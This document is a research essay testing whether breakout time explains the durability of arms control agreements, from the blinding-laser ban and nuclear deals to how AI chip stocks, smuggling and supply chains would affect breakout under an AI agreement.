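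The ban has probably held mainly because blinding lasers have little military value. American forces took two kinds of laser weapon to the Gulf War and did not use them, although the Army's lawyers had approved such weapons and no treaty forbade them. People who had worked on the American programmes told Human Rights Watch that the weapons would add little on a battlefield full of accurate long-range missiles. An operator could not easily tell whether the beam had hit anyone. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban and had reason to emphasise this, but the Pentagon came to a similar view. Jan Lodal, a senior official there, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. In the White House's *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (1997), President Bill Clinton told the Senate that American forces did not need blinding lasers.

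The US Marine Corps still wanted a laser weapon in 1995, and several other countries were funding research. But armies had other ways to do most of what a blinding laser could do. They could shoot an enemy soldier, or use a dazzler to temporarily impair the vision of a driver they did not want to kill. Dazzlers suit the ban because armies can keep them without breaking it, though they also keep much of the technology relevant to blinding lasers in service.

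Revulsion helps to explain why the American position changed when it did. The lasers were as useful in September 1995 as in January, but by September Congress, campaigners and newspapers had made them embarrassing. Lodal also said that blinding made many people uncomfortable, "whether legal or not". Early that year, the American commander in Somalia had forbidden his troops to use their experimental lasers even to dazzle people. But American military lawyers had defended blinding for years, and it is hard to believe that discomfort alone would have made the Pentagon give up a weapon it considered important.

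The rule also restricted its members very little. Rangefinders, target markers, dazzlers and lasers that destroy equipment all remained legal. The Senate committee valued the protocol partly because it confirmed that other battlefield lasers were legitimate, and noted that American forces already complied. A broader ban might have led armies to stay outside it or look for ways around it. But the members' good record is less impressive because the rule was so narrow.

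A short expected breakout time may even have helped create the ban. Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting predicted that rich countries would have these weapons to themselves for at most twenty or thirty years. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written with a Harvard Law School clinic in 2015, argues that this helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had them. An army with a lasting monopoly would have had less reason to agree. But the ease of copying the weapon also made cheating easier.

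Schell's theory of deterrence fits less well. Most armies have lasers they could use to retaliate, but American officials said they held back because they did not want the weapon, and did not cite fear of retaliation. Schelling's argument fits the record better, since a short lead in these weapons is worth too little to start a race.

### Is the ban a useful precedent?

*Precedent for Preemption* presented the protocol as a model for banning fully autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. It argued that both weapons offended public conscience, threatened civilians and would spread easily. It also responded to governments that feared a ban would hinder legitimate technology, noting that since 1995 armies had continued to develop lasers for guiding weapons and laser eye surgery had become routine.

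The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that the laser ban succeeded because of conditions that autonomous weapons do not meet. She combined her own historical study with one by Sean Watts into a list of twelve features that make a ban more likely to succeed, such as an ineffective weapon, available alternatives, a clear and narrow rule, and violations that others can identify. Blinding lasers have many of these features. Autonomous weapons, she argued, clearly have only one, the interest of campaigners. Such weapons can react faster than people and go where people would not survive, armies already use some of them, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a weapon was choosing its own targets.

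Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of this objection. In its memorandum, it accepted that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but argued that this made a ban more urgent. Crootof found this reply inadequate because it did not address whether states would give up something so useful. Her objection is sound, since governments do not become more willing to give up a weapon because it is more dangerous. Rosert and Sauer's *How not to stop the killer robots* also compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers and landmines, and concluded that it was unlikely to succeed with the same strategy.

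The history of the protocol still gives supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons some encouragement. A government can defend a weapon for years and abandon it within months, as the United States did in 1995, so its current opposition does not prove that it will never agree to a ban. But negotiators could satisfy the Pentagon then by exempting almost every laser it wanted to keep. Crootof observed that states had not agreed on what separates the autonomous weapons already in service from those that campaigners want to ban. If states settled that disagreement by exempting every useful weapon, a ban might hold as well as the one on blinding lasers while preventing very little.

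## Do other explanations fit the cases better than breakout time?

If breakout time decided whether bans hold, the agreements in this table that had long breakout times should have lasted and those that had short ones should have failed. The ratings of detection and military value are rough judgements.

| Case | Published breakout time | Detection | Military value | Still in force? | Mostly kept? | Weapon kept out of service and use? | Does the hypothesis predict this? |
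|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran deal, 2015 | About a year, for the uranium | Strong at known plants, weaker elsewhere | High | No | By Iran, until 2019 | Yes, as of 2026 | No |
| North Korea's freeze, 1994 | Months, for the plutonium | Strong for plutonium, weak for uranium | High | No, ended after eight years | On plutonium | No, first test in 2006 | Partly |
| Japan in the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three to five years for a warhead, far less for the material | Strong | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the estimate covers the whole weapon |
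| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Years, for the radars | Strong, by satellite | High | No, ended after thirty years | Yes, with one serious breach | Yes, while it lasted | Yes |
| Iraq's disarmament, 1991 | Weeks to months, for chemical and biological weapons | Strong until 1998, then poor until late 2002 | High | No, ended by invasion | Eventually | Yes | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Days to six months, from Iraq | Good at declared plants, poor elsewhere | Moderate | Yes | By most members | No | Only on use |
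| Biological Weapons Convention | Weeks to months, from Iraq | Poor | Low | Yes | By most members | No documented use in battle | No |
| Blinding laser protocol | None | Poor | Low | Yes | As far as anyone knows | No documented use | No |

Only the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty clearly fits the breakout-time explanation. North Korea's freeze collapsed, but it lasted eight years even though the country could have obtained the plutonium within months. The chemical, biological and laser weapons bans remain in force, although a party could break any of them quickly. The United States left the Iran deal while Iran's breakout time was still a year.

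Good detection alone does not explain which bans held, either. Inspectors watched Iran's known plants and North Korea's fuel rods closely, yet the agreements with both countries ended. Nobody inspects for germ weapons or blinding lasers, and the bans on both are still in force.

Military value fits the cases better than breakout time does. Both bans on weapons of low value survive, with no documented use in battle. The ban on chemical weapons, which have some value, also survives, but several governments have broken it. Four of the five agreements on the most valuable capabilities have ended, and only Japan's survives. But it is easy to call a weapon useless once armies have stopped wanting it. The United States also ended two of those four agreements, the ones with Iran and Iraq, even though it did not want the banned capability for itself.

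### Telling weapons from civilian goods

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain arms control by two features of the technology. The first is distinguishability, or how easily others can tell its military form from its civilian form. Vaynman and Volpe judge this by physical appearance, how much of their development the two forms share, whether states deploy them in visibly different ways, and how fast a state could convert one into the other.

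Conversion speed is close to breakout time for a country that starts with a civilian industry. Vaynman and Volpe treat it as part of the detection problem, because a slow conversion gives other countries more time to observe it. They do not separately consider the time those countries would need to respond.

The second feature is integration, or how deeply a technology is embedded in a country's armed forces and wider economy. A technology with many uses and a low cost for each extra unit is highly integrated. Integration matters because inspectors see more than the banned item. An inspector checking a drone factory for armed models may learn how to attack the country's other drones, or may steal trade secrets. An inspector in an enrichment plant, by contrast, learns little about the army. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would spy on their nuclear industry, but they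 mentioned no risk to anything outside it.

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed every weapon and weapon-carrying vehicle that states have used since the industrial revolution, and checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. This gave 24 technologies. Some of these changed over time. Drones, for example, became harder to tell from civilian models after about 2006. Vaynman and Volpe divided such technologies into periods, which brought the total to 29 episodes. For each episode, they weighed the four attributes to rate distinguishability as high or low, and rated integration separately for military and civilian uses. They then looked at whether states had reached an agreement, how the parties monitored it, and what had worried the negotiators.

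| Distinguishability | Integration | What the theory predicts | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Few obstacles to agreement | 2 | 2 |
| Low | Low | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections | 6 | 3 |
| High | High | Agreement possible with little or no inspection | 16 | 16, of which 3 only on defeated countries |
| Low | High | Almost no agreements | 5 | 1, without verification |

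They call the last group the "dead zone", since states there need close inspection but cannot safely allow it. In 1967 the superpowers could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections because American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from armed ones. But space technology had moved into the dead zone by the late 1970s, when a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

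Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because they rated the technologies themselves, knowing the outcomes. For example, they give the same ratings to chemical technology and modern biotechnology. Both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the military uses are hard to distinguish from the civilian ones. Yet they put biotechnology in the dead zone, where the theory predicts roughly a treaty without inspectors, and chemistry in the group where it predicts inspections. If both were in the same group, either the chemical or the biological weapons convention would fit the theory badly.

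The theory is also more about which agreements states can reach than whether they keep them. The Biological Weapons Convention is the exception in the dead zone and has been in force for half a century. The ban on blinding lasers is also hard to fit into the theory. Vaynman and Volpe rate laser weapons as easy to tell from civilian lasers, but the ban depends on telling a blinding weapon from a military rangefinder.

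They expect artificial intelligence to end up in the dead zone, because military and civilian systems will look alike from outside and states will put AI into almost everything. They suggest that states regulate the use of such technologies instead of their possession. Other countries can observe an attack without inspecting any laboratory, but by then the damage has happened.

### The risk of letting inspectors in

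Coe and Vaynman (2019) conclude in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the obstacle to agreements is what else inspectors would see if they had enough access to detect cheating. Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreement. The usual explanation for why they rarely do is fear of secret cheating, but a country could remove that fear by giving inspectors enough access.

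In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. In each period the first state can pay for an attempt to arm. If the attempt succeeds, the other side finds out at once. If it fails, the other side may detect it anyway. Ignoring the discount that people put on future gains, an agreement can deter cheating if

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − c

p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, d is the chance of detecting a failed attempt, and c is the cost of trying. G is how much better off the cheater is with the weapon than caught without it. S is what the agreement saves the two sides together, which is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance and take away as a punishment.

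The faster a state could arm, the larger the share of failed attempts the other side must detect for the agreement to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 10, G is 30, c is 1 and a period is a month. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a cheater needs ten months on average, and the other side must detect at least 11% of failed attempts. If the chance of success rises to 25%, the average falls to four months and the required detection rate rises to 53%.

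A state may be unable to accept closer monitoring because inspectors can also learn where its forces are weak. An agreement therefore needs monitoring intrusive enough to deter cheating but not so revealing that the inspecting side would rather use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the sides can't reach an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman argue that states could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed nothing except violations, even on a weapon that one side could build quickly and the other could answer only slowly. With perfect monitoring, a state would learn immediately that its rival had cheated and would respond no more slowly than it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. Both sides would save money for as long as the agreement lasted.

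This argument challenges the idea that a ban needs a positive response window, but it assumes that keeping the agreement does not slow the response. A country that has scrapped its weapons and lost the people who knew how to make them may respond more slowly than if it had never signed. The argument is stronger for a state that gave up only the right to attack or to build more.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three groups of cases, including Iraq. Saddam Hussein resisted inspections of his palaces and of the office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes and also protected him from assassination. American intelligence had placed people in earlier inspection teams while it was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not endangered Saddam, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive ones, and there would have been no war in 2003. That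 probably goes too far, since Saddam also seems to have hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended.

Their second group concerns the years between the world wars, when the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so other countries could follow the work through spies and newspapers and would have had time to react. But aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors. Britain did not want any, and the head of its navy ministry feared inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how few military supplies Britain had.

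The last group comes from the Cold War. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty allowed more limited inspections. A sensor at a Soviet missile factory would show whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

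### Whether states want the ban

Both of these studies assume that states want an agreement and ask what stands in the way. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, also ask how much states want one. They call this desirability, and it depends on a weapon's military value compared with its horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the risk of upsetting the political order. The other half of their account is feasibility. A ban is more feasible if the rule is clear, states can obey it and check that others do, and few countries have to agree.

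Military value matters most in their account. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but the countries that have them keep them because nothing else does the same job. This fits the table well. Clarity also helps to explain some failures that have nothing to do with breakout time. Before the First World War, the law required a submarine to surface and take a merchant ship's crew on board before sinking the ship. Germany tried at first to comply, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. The countries at war already had submarines, so the only question was how to use them.

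A rule can also fail by accident. Lamberth and Scharre recount that Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War, until German crews lost their way in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint soon collapsed. They also cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led the other to retaliate in kind. Such cases support Schell's view that fear of retaliation keeps bans in place, though they concern weapons both sides already had.

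Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the New START nuclear treaty. They rate six as failures, three as short-lived, and most of the others as at least partly successful. Their standard is fairly generous, because an agreement can count as a success if it restrained states for a time. Even so, they call the interwar naval treaties short-lived, while Coe and Vaynman treat them as the most successful limits of their period.

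Breakout time is not one of their factors, but they discuss something like it when comparing agreements meant to stop weapons from spreading. They attribute the success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the difficulty of building a nuclear weapon. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, while many people at the time expected 25 to 30 within a few decades. An arrangement to limit exports of missiles and drones has done less well because drones have spread so fast. This is good evidence that a long breakout time helps for countries that start with little. But Japan and the other countries with advanced nuclear industries could build a weapon much sooner, so they must have other reasons not to.

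Other writers give more weight to politics than to any property of the weapon. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that one should ask why adversaries would negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, sees Cold War arms control partly as a joint effort by the superpowers to contain threats to their dominance. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the Nixon administration had several aims for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. If so, a treaty can lose support when one of its purposes disappears, however long a breakout would take. Trachtenberg (2025) goes further, arguing that the aims of the United States and its rivals are too opposed for meaningful arms control to be possible. The Cold War treaties are evidence against that as a general rule, since the two governments that signed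 them were enemies.

### How many treaties have inspectors

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, taken from a database at Uppsala University, into four levels by how compliance is checked. At the top level, an independent body verifies compliance. At the two middle levels, members report on themselves and nobody checks, or they can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40% of the agreements, or about fifty, are at the lowest level, which has no oversight.

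States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving the American and Russian nuclear arsenals without a formal monitoring system.

Wan and colleagues call treaties without enforcement fragile, but they counted types of oversight, not how long treaties lasted or how well members kept them, so their figures can't show that verified bans hold better. Some treaties may lack inspectors because nobody wants the weapon enough to cheat, and others because states can see violations without help. For example, the interwar naval treaties had no inspectors because battleships were hard to hide.

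The decline in new verified agreements since the 1990s suggests technology is only part of the explanation. Coe and Vaynman suspect that satellites and electronic surveillance made agreements more common in the late twentieth century. Both have improved since, but states have almost stopped making new ones. Wan and colleagues think states accept inspection only when they feel vulnerable and trust each other. Coe and Vaynman doubt trust is necessary, because good enough monitoring would replace it. But states have to agree to the monitoring first, and that may take some trust.

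### What breakout time adds

Isolating the effect of breakout time requires comparing bans that have similar detection and military value but different breakout times. The closest match in the table is its four nuclear agreements with strong detection at known sites. Japan has kept the Non-Proliferation Treaty for fifty years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, North Korea's freeze eight, and the Iran deal not quite three before the United States left. Ranked from longest to shortest breakout time, the missile treaty comes first, followed by the Iran deal, North Korea's freeze and, if only the material counts, Japan. This ranking has little in common with the ranking by how long the agreements have lasted.

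Breakout time has a clearer effect on what states agree to and how they check it. Interwar governments limited the weapon that took years to build and gave up on limiting the one that factories could turn out quickly. The missile treaty's negotiators concentrated on radars for the same reason. The IAEA also inspects material more often if it can be turned into a weapon faster. In each case, as in Coe and Vaynman's model, the time needed to build the weapon determined how closely others had to watch, and states then decided whether they could accept that much monitoring.

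Breakout time also matters apart from its role in detection. If the other parties need longer to respond than a violator needs to build the weapon, a longer breakout time can make up the difference, but better inspection cannot. The extra warning matters most when the weapon could decide a war, somebody wants it, and the other parties have actually given up their own. Few of the historical cases meet all these conditions. Countries don't need a year's warning of a blinding laser, and the United States could threaten Iran with overwhelming force whether or not Iran had enough uranium for a bomb.

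### Why the evidence is weak

Eight cases are too few to separate three explanations. If breakout time, detection and military value are each rated simply high or low, there are eight possible combinations, and the table has no example of several of them. It has no weapon of low value with a long breakout time, perhaps because states don't spend years building weapons they have little use for. Adding cases would only partly solve this, because many agreements share the same members and the same rivalry. When relations between Washington and Moscow improved or worsened, several treaties were affected at once.

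Even a well-documented case can support more than one explanation. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964 but agreed on similar limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference mainly to better satellites. Vaynman, who co-wrote both accounts, and Volpe attribute it mainly to the missiles' move into underground silos, while space rockets still flew from open launch pads. Both changes had happened by 1972, so this case alone can't show which mattered more.

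The breakout times are also unreliable, partly because the people who produced them had political reasons to prefer a high or a low number. The Obama administration was defending its deal with Iran when it promised a breakout time of a year, and Saddam's minister was giving his estimate to a dictator. The figures also measure different things. Iran's are for producing the material for one weapon, Iraq's are for restarting a programme, and Japan's is for building a prototype warhead.

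Treaties also change breakout time, which is supposed to explain whether they hold. Both the Iran deal and the chemical convention lengthened it. Breakout times will therefore tend to be long under treaties that hold and short after treaties collapse, even if breakout time had no influence on either result. Measuring breakout time before each treaty would avoid this problem. Iran's was short before the deal, so the deal's failure fits the hypothesis better by that measure, although the American reasons for leaving do not change.

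Perhaps the most serious problem is that states choose which agreements to sign. If they avoid bans that look impossible to verify, the weapons that are quickest to build and easiest to hide will mostly be missing from any list of treaties. The bans they do sign on quickly built weapons will then be those with some other advantage, such as covering a weapon nobody wants, and breakout time will seem to matter less than it does. Vaynman and Volpe reduce this problem by also studying failed negotiations and weapons that states never tried to limit.

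Limits that the winners of a war impose on the losers might offer another way around this problem, since the winners need not choose limits that are easy to verify. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to check whether about 7,000 German factories were making weapons. Vaynman and Volpe cite a historian who found that the inspectors struggled to tell military machinery from civilian, and that one firm made artillery under cover of railway work. Coe and Vaynman, relying on British government records, say that the system worked. Even if the two accounts agreed, we could infer little from Germany's compliance about a country free to refuse, because Germany had just lost a war.

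The same selection affects technologies that nobody has tried to ban. Vaynman and Volpe left semiconductors and high-performance computers out of their data because these are components and means of production, not weapons. They would have rated both as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, like the technologies in the dead zone. But they did not count the lack of treaties on either as support for the theory, because states had seen little to gain from limiting them.

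## How do chip stocks and the chip supply chain affect AI breakout time?

No arms control treaty limits AI chips, but American export controls on China have tested whether a few countries can keep the best chips from another. The results help show how long a government would need to get the hardware if it broke an AI agreement. That depends mostly on whether it already had enough chips when it decided to do so.

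A defector with enough chips needs to take them off other work, connect them if they are in different places, and start training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, says that getting newly delivered chips running in a data centre can take weeks or months. A defector whose chips are already running could skip most of that delay. A defector with too few chips must buy or make more. If nobody will sell to it, it may have to replace an industry spread over several countries, and by some forecasts the hardest part could take until the late 2030s.

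A defector with working chip factories falls in between. In its model of Chinese production, Epoch assumes that even with the whole supply chain running, it takes five months from starting to make a chip's memory to finishing the chip.

### The chips that already exist

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of one H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022, measured by the maximum number of simple calculations it can do per second. A Google chip that can do 2.3 times as many counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The measure doesn't include memory, networking or software, so it overstates the performance of chips that are weak in those areas, as Chinese chips tend to be.

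Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts of power. Epoch estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. The capacity that companies added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch expects Nvidia alone to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than its January estimate for the whole world's stock.

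Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Other owners include smaller cloud companies, Chinese companies and national laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models, rent nearly all the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

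The chips are also concentrated in large data centres. In September 2026, 86 sites held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since. A campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic had about 470,000 at the end of 2025, and the largest site now has more than a million. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that systems with more than 10,000 chips were still rare in 2019.

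This concentration makes monitoring easier, since inspectors could cover a large part of the world's compute by visiting fewer than a hundred places. But it would also help a government that wanted to break out openly, because the government could order a handful of companies to hand over data centres that are already built, powered and staffed. It would then have the hardware at once, whereas Iran under its nuclear deal was about a year from having enough uranium for a bomb.

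The remaining 56% is harder to track. Epoch's ownership figures show which company controls a chip but not which country it is in, and they assign a sizeable minority of chips to unnamed "other" owners. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage seems to have improved since, though the two datasets count slightly different things.

### Chips missing from the official counts

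Estimates of smuggling give some idea of how many chips an inspection system might miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, and found nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers may have sent to China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate, which allows for undetected cases, is 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk had a median of 452,000 and a range almost as wide.

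The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch considers 10% to 80% plausible. Its central estimate of smuggled compute equals about 3% of the world's stock at the time but a third of China's. At its highest estimate, most of China's AI compute would have come from smugglers.

These figures are an uncertain guide to a future treaty. Reselling smuggled chips is legal in China, so the smugglers mostly had to fear foreign governments. If China signed a treaty, its own government would also have to look for undeclared chips. But if the government wanted to cheat, it could hide chips as Syria hid its bombs, and an initial declaration could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips. The central estimate is more chips than the Indiana campus holds.

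If that estimate is right, China had about two million H100-equivalents in total. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million at the same date, for both research and serving customers. China therefore probably had enough chips to attempt anything OpenAI could do with its own in 2025, and the United States had several times as many as China. China's chips would have been harder to use together, because they belonged to many companies and were of several incompatible types. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one of Huawei's data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% as many as Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world.

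Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and Epoch's figures for China don't include them. Those chips would be of little use in an open breakout, because their foreign owners could cut off access.

### Who makes new chips

A defector that needs more chips than it has, and can't buy them, must replace several sets of suppliers. Chip designers are probably the easiest to replace. Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI compute and those of Google and Amazon for much of the rest, but China already has several designers, including Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba. Their chips are worse, however. Epoch expects Huawei's to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and the processor in Huawei's best current chip does about half as many calculations per second as an H100. Software is also a problem. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model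 on Huawei chips, it couldn't complete the training even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

Fewer companies can handle fabrication, the printing of circuits on silicon wafers. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's main chips, and only Samsung and Intel have used similarly advanced processes. The industry names each generation of process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser circuits. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre ones. SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, can fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can with the process it uses for Nvidia's newest chips, and Epoch expects that gap to last through 2030.

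An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, and its supply was the main limit on China's AI chip production in 2026. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, is expanding from 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025 to a forecast 100,000 in 2028, though its technology is about two generations behind.

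China delayed the shortage by stockpiling. Before American controls took effect in December 2024, its companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory, enough for one to two million AI chips. Epoch expected them to use up the stockpile in 2026. A future defector could also stockpile memory before an agreement took effect, or afterward if the agreement counted only finished chips.

The next step, packaging, joins the processors and memory on a base with thousands of tiny wires. Nvidia depends on TSMC for this as well. A packaging mistake ruins expensive parts that already worked, so a new supplier would waste many parts while it learned. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips by late 2028, mostly by putting larger or more processors in each package, so it needs its packaging partners to improve fast.

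The hardest supplier to replace is ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines factories use to print circuits with light. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that manufacturers need for the densest circuits, and each costs more than $200 million. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* reports that one machine has over 100,000 components and that ASML has 5,100 suppliers. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, and none has reached China since.

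Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these, called immersion machines, focus the light through water and can make 7-nanometre chips if the factory prints each layer in several passes. ASML has nearly 99% of the market for immersion machines too, but China imported about 180 DUV machines of various kinds between 2021 and 2024. Factories can keep using the machines they already have after a ban on further sales, so a country with immersion machines could still make some AI chips.

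The United States depends on the same companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruption of the chip supply as the United States, so a disruption would harm American industry less, but would still harm it. An American government that broke an agreement could also lose these suppliers. But it would have by far the largest existing stock of chips, so it would probably feel the loss much later than anyone else.

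### When could China do without foreign suppliers?

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, according to Epoch, but together they will equal only 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Only about 240,000 of the chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, while half of all the chips use a slower type of memory that Chinese companies can also make. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

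The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. This is close to Epoch's estimate that Nvidia outproduces Huawei by nearly 200 times in 2026, counting only Huawei chips that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Counting all Huawei chips, Epoch puts the gap at about 25 times. The Council also calculates that US sales of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would exceed what China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. A change in export policy could therefore get chips to China much sooner than its own factories could.

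Under a ban with a fixed limit, China's absolute chip output would matter more than its output relative to Nvidia's, which is useful for judging who leads in AI. On Epoch's most optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but roughly as many as the whole world had at the start of 2026. China could therefore remain far behind and still make enough chips in a year to pass a limit set at today's level of AI.

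Forecasts for Chinese lithography differ by a decade or more. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its estimates on ASML's history. The industry took 23 years, from 1997 to 2020, to go from serious work on EUV to commercial 5-nanometre chips. On the same timeline, China would reach that stage in 2038 if it started serious work in 2015, or in 2044 if it started in 2021. The group also judged that China's 2025 prototype resembled ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008, which points to 2039 or 2037 respectively. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that analysts at the bank UBS placed China's abilities at about ASML's 2004 level.

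| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026, reported by AI Futures Project | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 7-nanometre chips at commercial scale by the mid-2030s | 5-nanometre chips at commercial scale by the late 2030s |
| UBS, September 2026, reported by TrendForce | High-volume production of machines in two to five years | Unlikely within a decade |

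Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. ASML had arguably pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006, but commercial production with them began only in 2019, so Patel and AI Futures Project could both be right. The standard for an AI agreement should probably lie somewhere between theirs. A government set on breaking a ban might accept costs and waste that would ruin a company, so it could start making chips before the machines were commercially viable. But training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, so a prototype that produces a few working samples would not be enough.

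China's EUV prototype can generate EUV light but has made no chips, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). More recently, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. They suspected that the publicity was meant partly to persuade the United States that its controls were pointless and partly to attract money. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* is similarly sceptical of Chinese announcements.

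China is further along with DUV. TrendForce reports that it began mass-producing its own immersion DUV machines in July 2026, and that it plans to make about five that year and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year. China already makes AI chips with DUV machines, so this progress could raise its chip output years before it has EUV.

ASML's history may be a poor guide to how quickly China will progress. China could move faster because its engineers know which approaches worked, some of them used to work for ASML, and the state is willing to fund development that no company could justify. It could also move slower. ASML had suppliers that already led the world in lenses and lasers, and it improved its machines together with the best chipmakers, whereas Chinese chipmakers have mostly avoided domestic lithography machines when they could get ASML's. AI Futures Project keeps its baseline dates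 but presents them as a starting point. Because they are based on only one company's record, they could easily be off by several years in either direction.

### Are chips like enriched uranium?

Chips share some of the features of enriched uranium that gave the Iran deal its year of warning. Both are physical goods that a country can make in quantity only with specialised machines, and outsiders can trace much of the supply. Limits on centrifuges slowed Iran's production of enriched uranium, and the ban on selling EUV machines to China has slowed its production of chips. Large stocks of chips are hard to hide. Epoch estimated the size of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia partly from satellite images and the power its cooling equipment could handle.

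Physics determines roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, so the IAEA's significant quantity does not fall every year, but AI has no such constant. An agreement would have to set a threshold number of chips and keep lowering it as algorithms improved, while the world's stock of chips kept growing. Inspectors who overlooked just 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 would have missed enough to supply a leading AI company.

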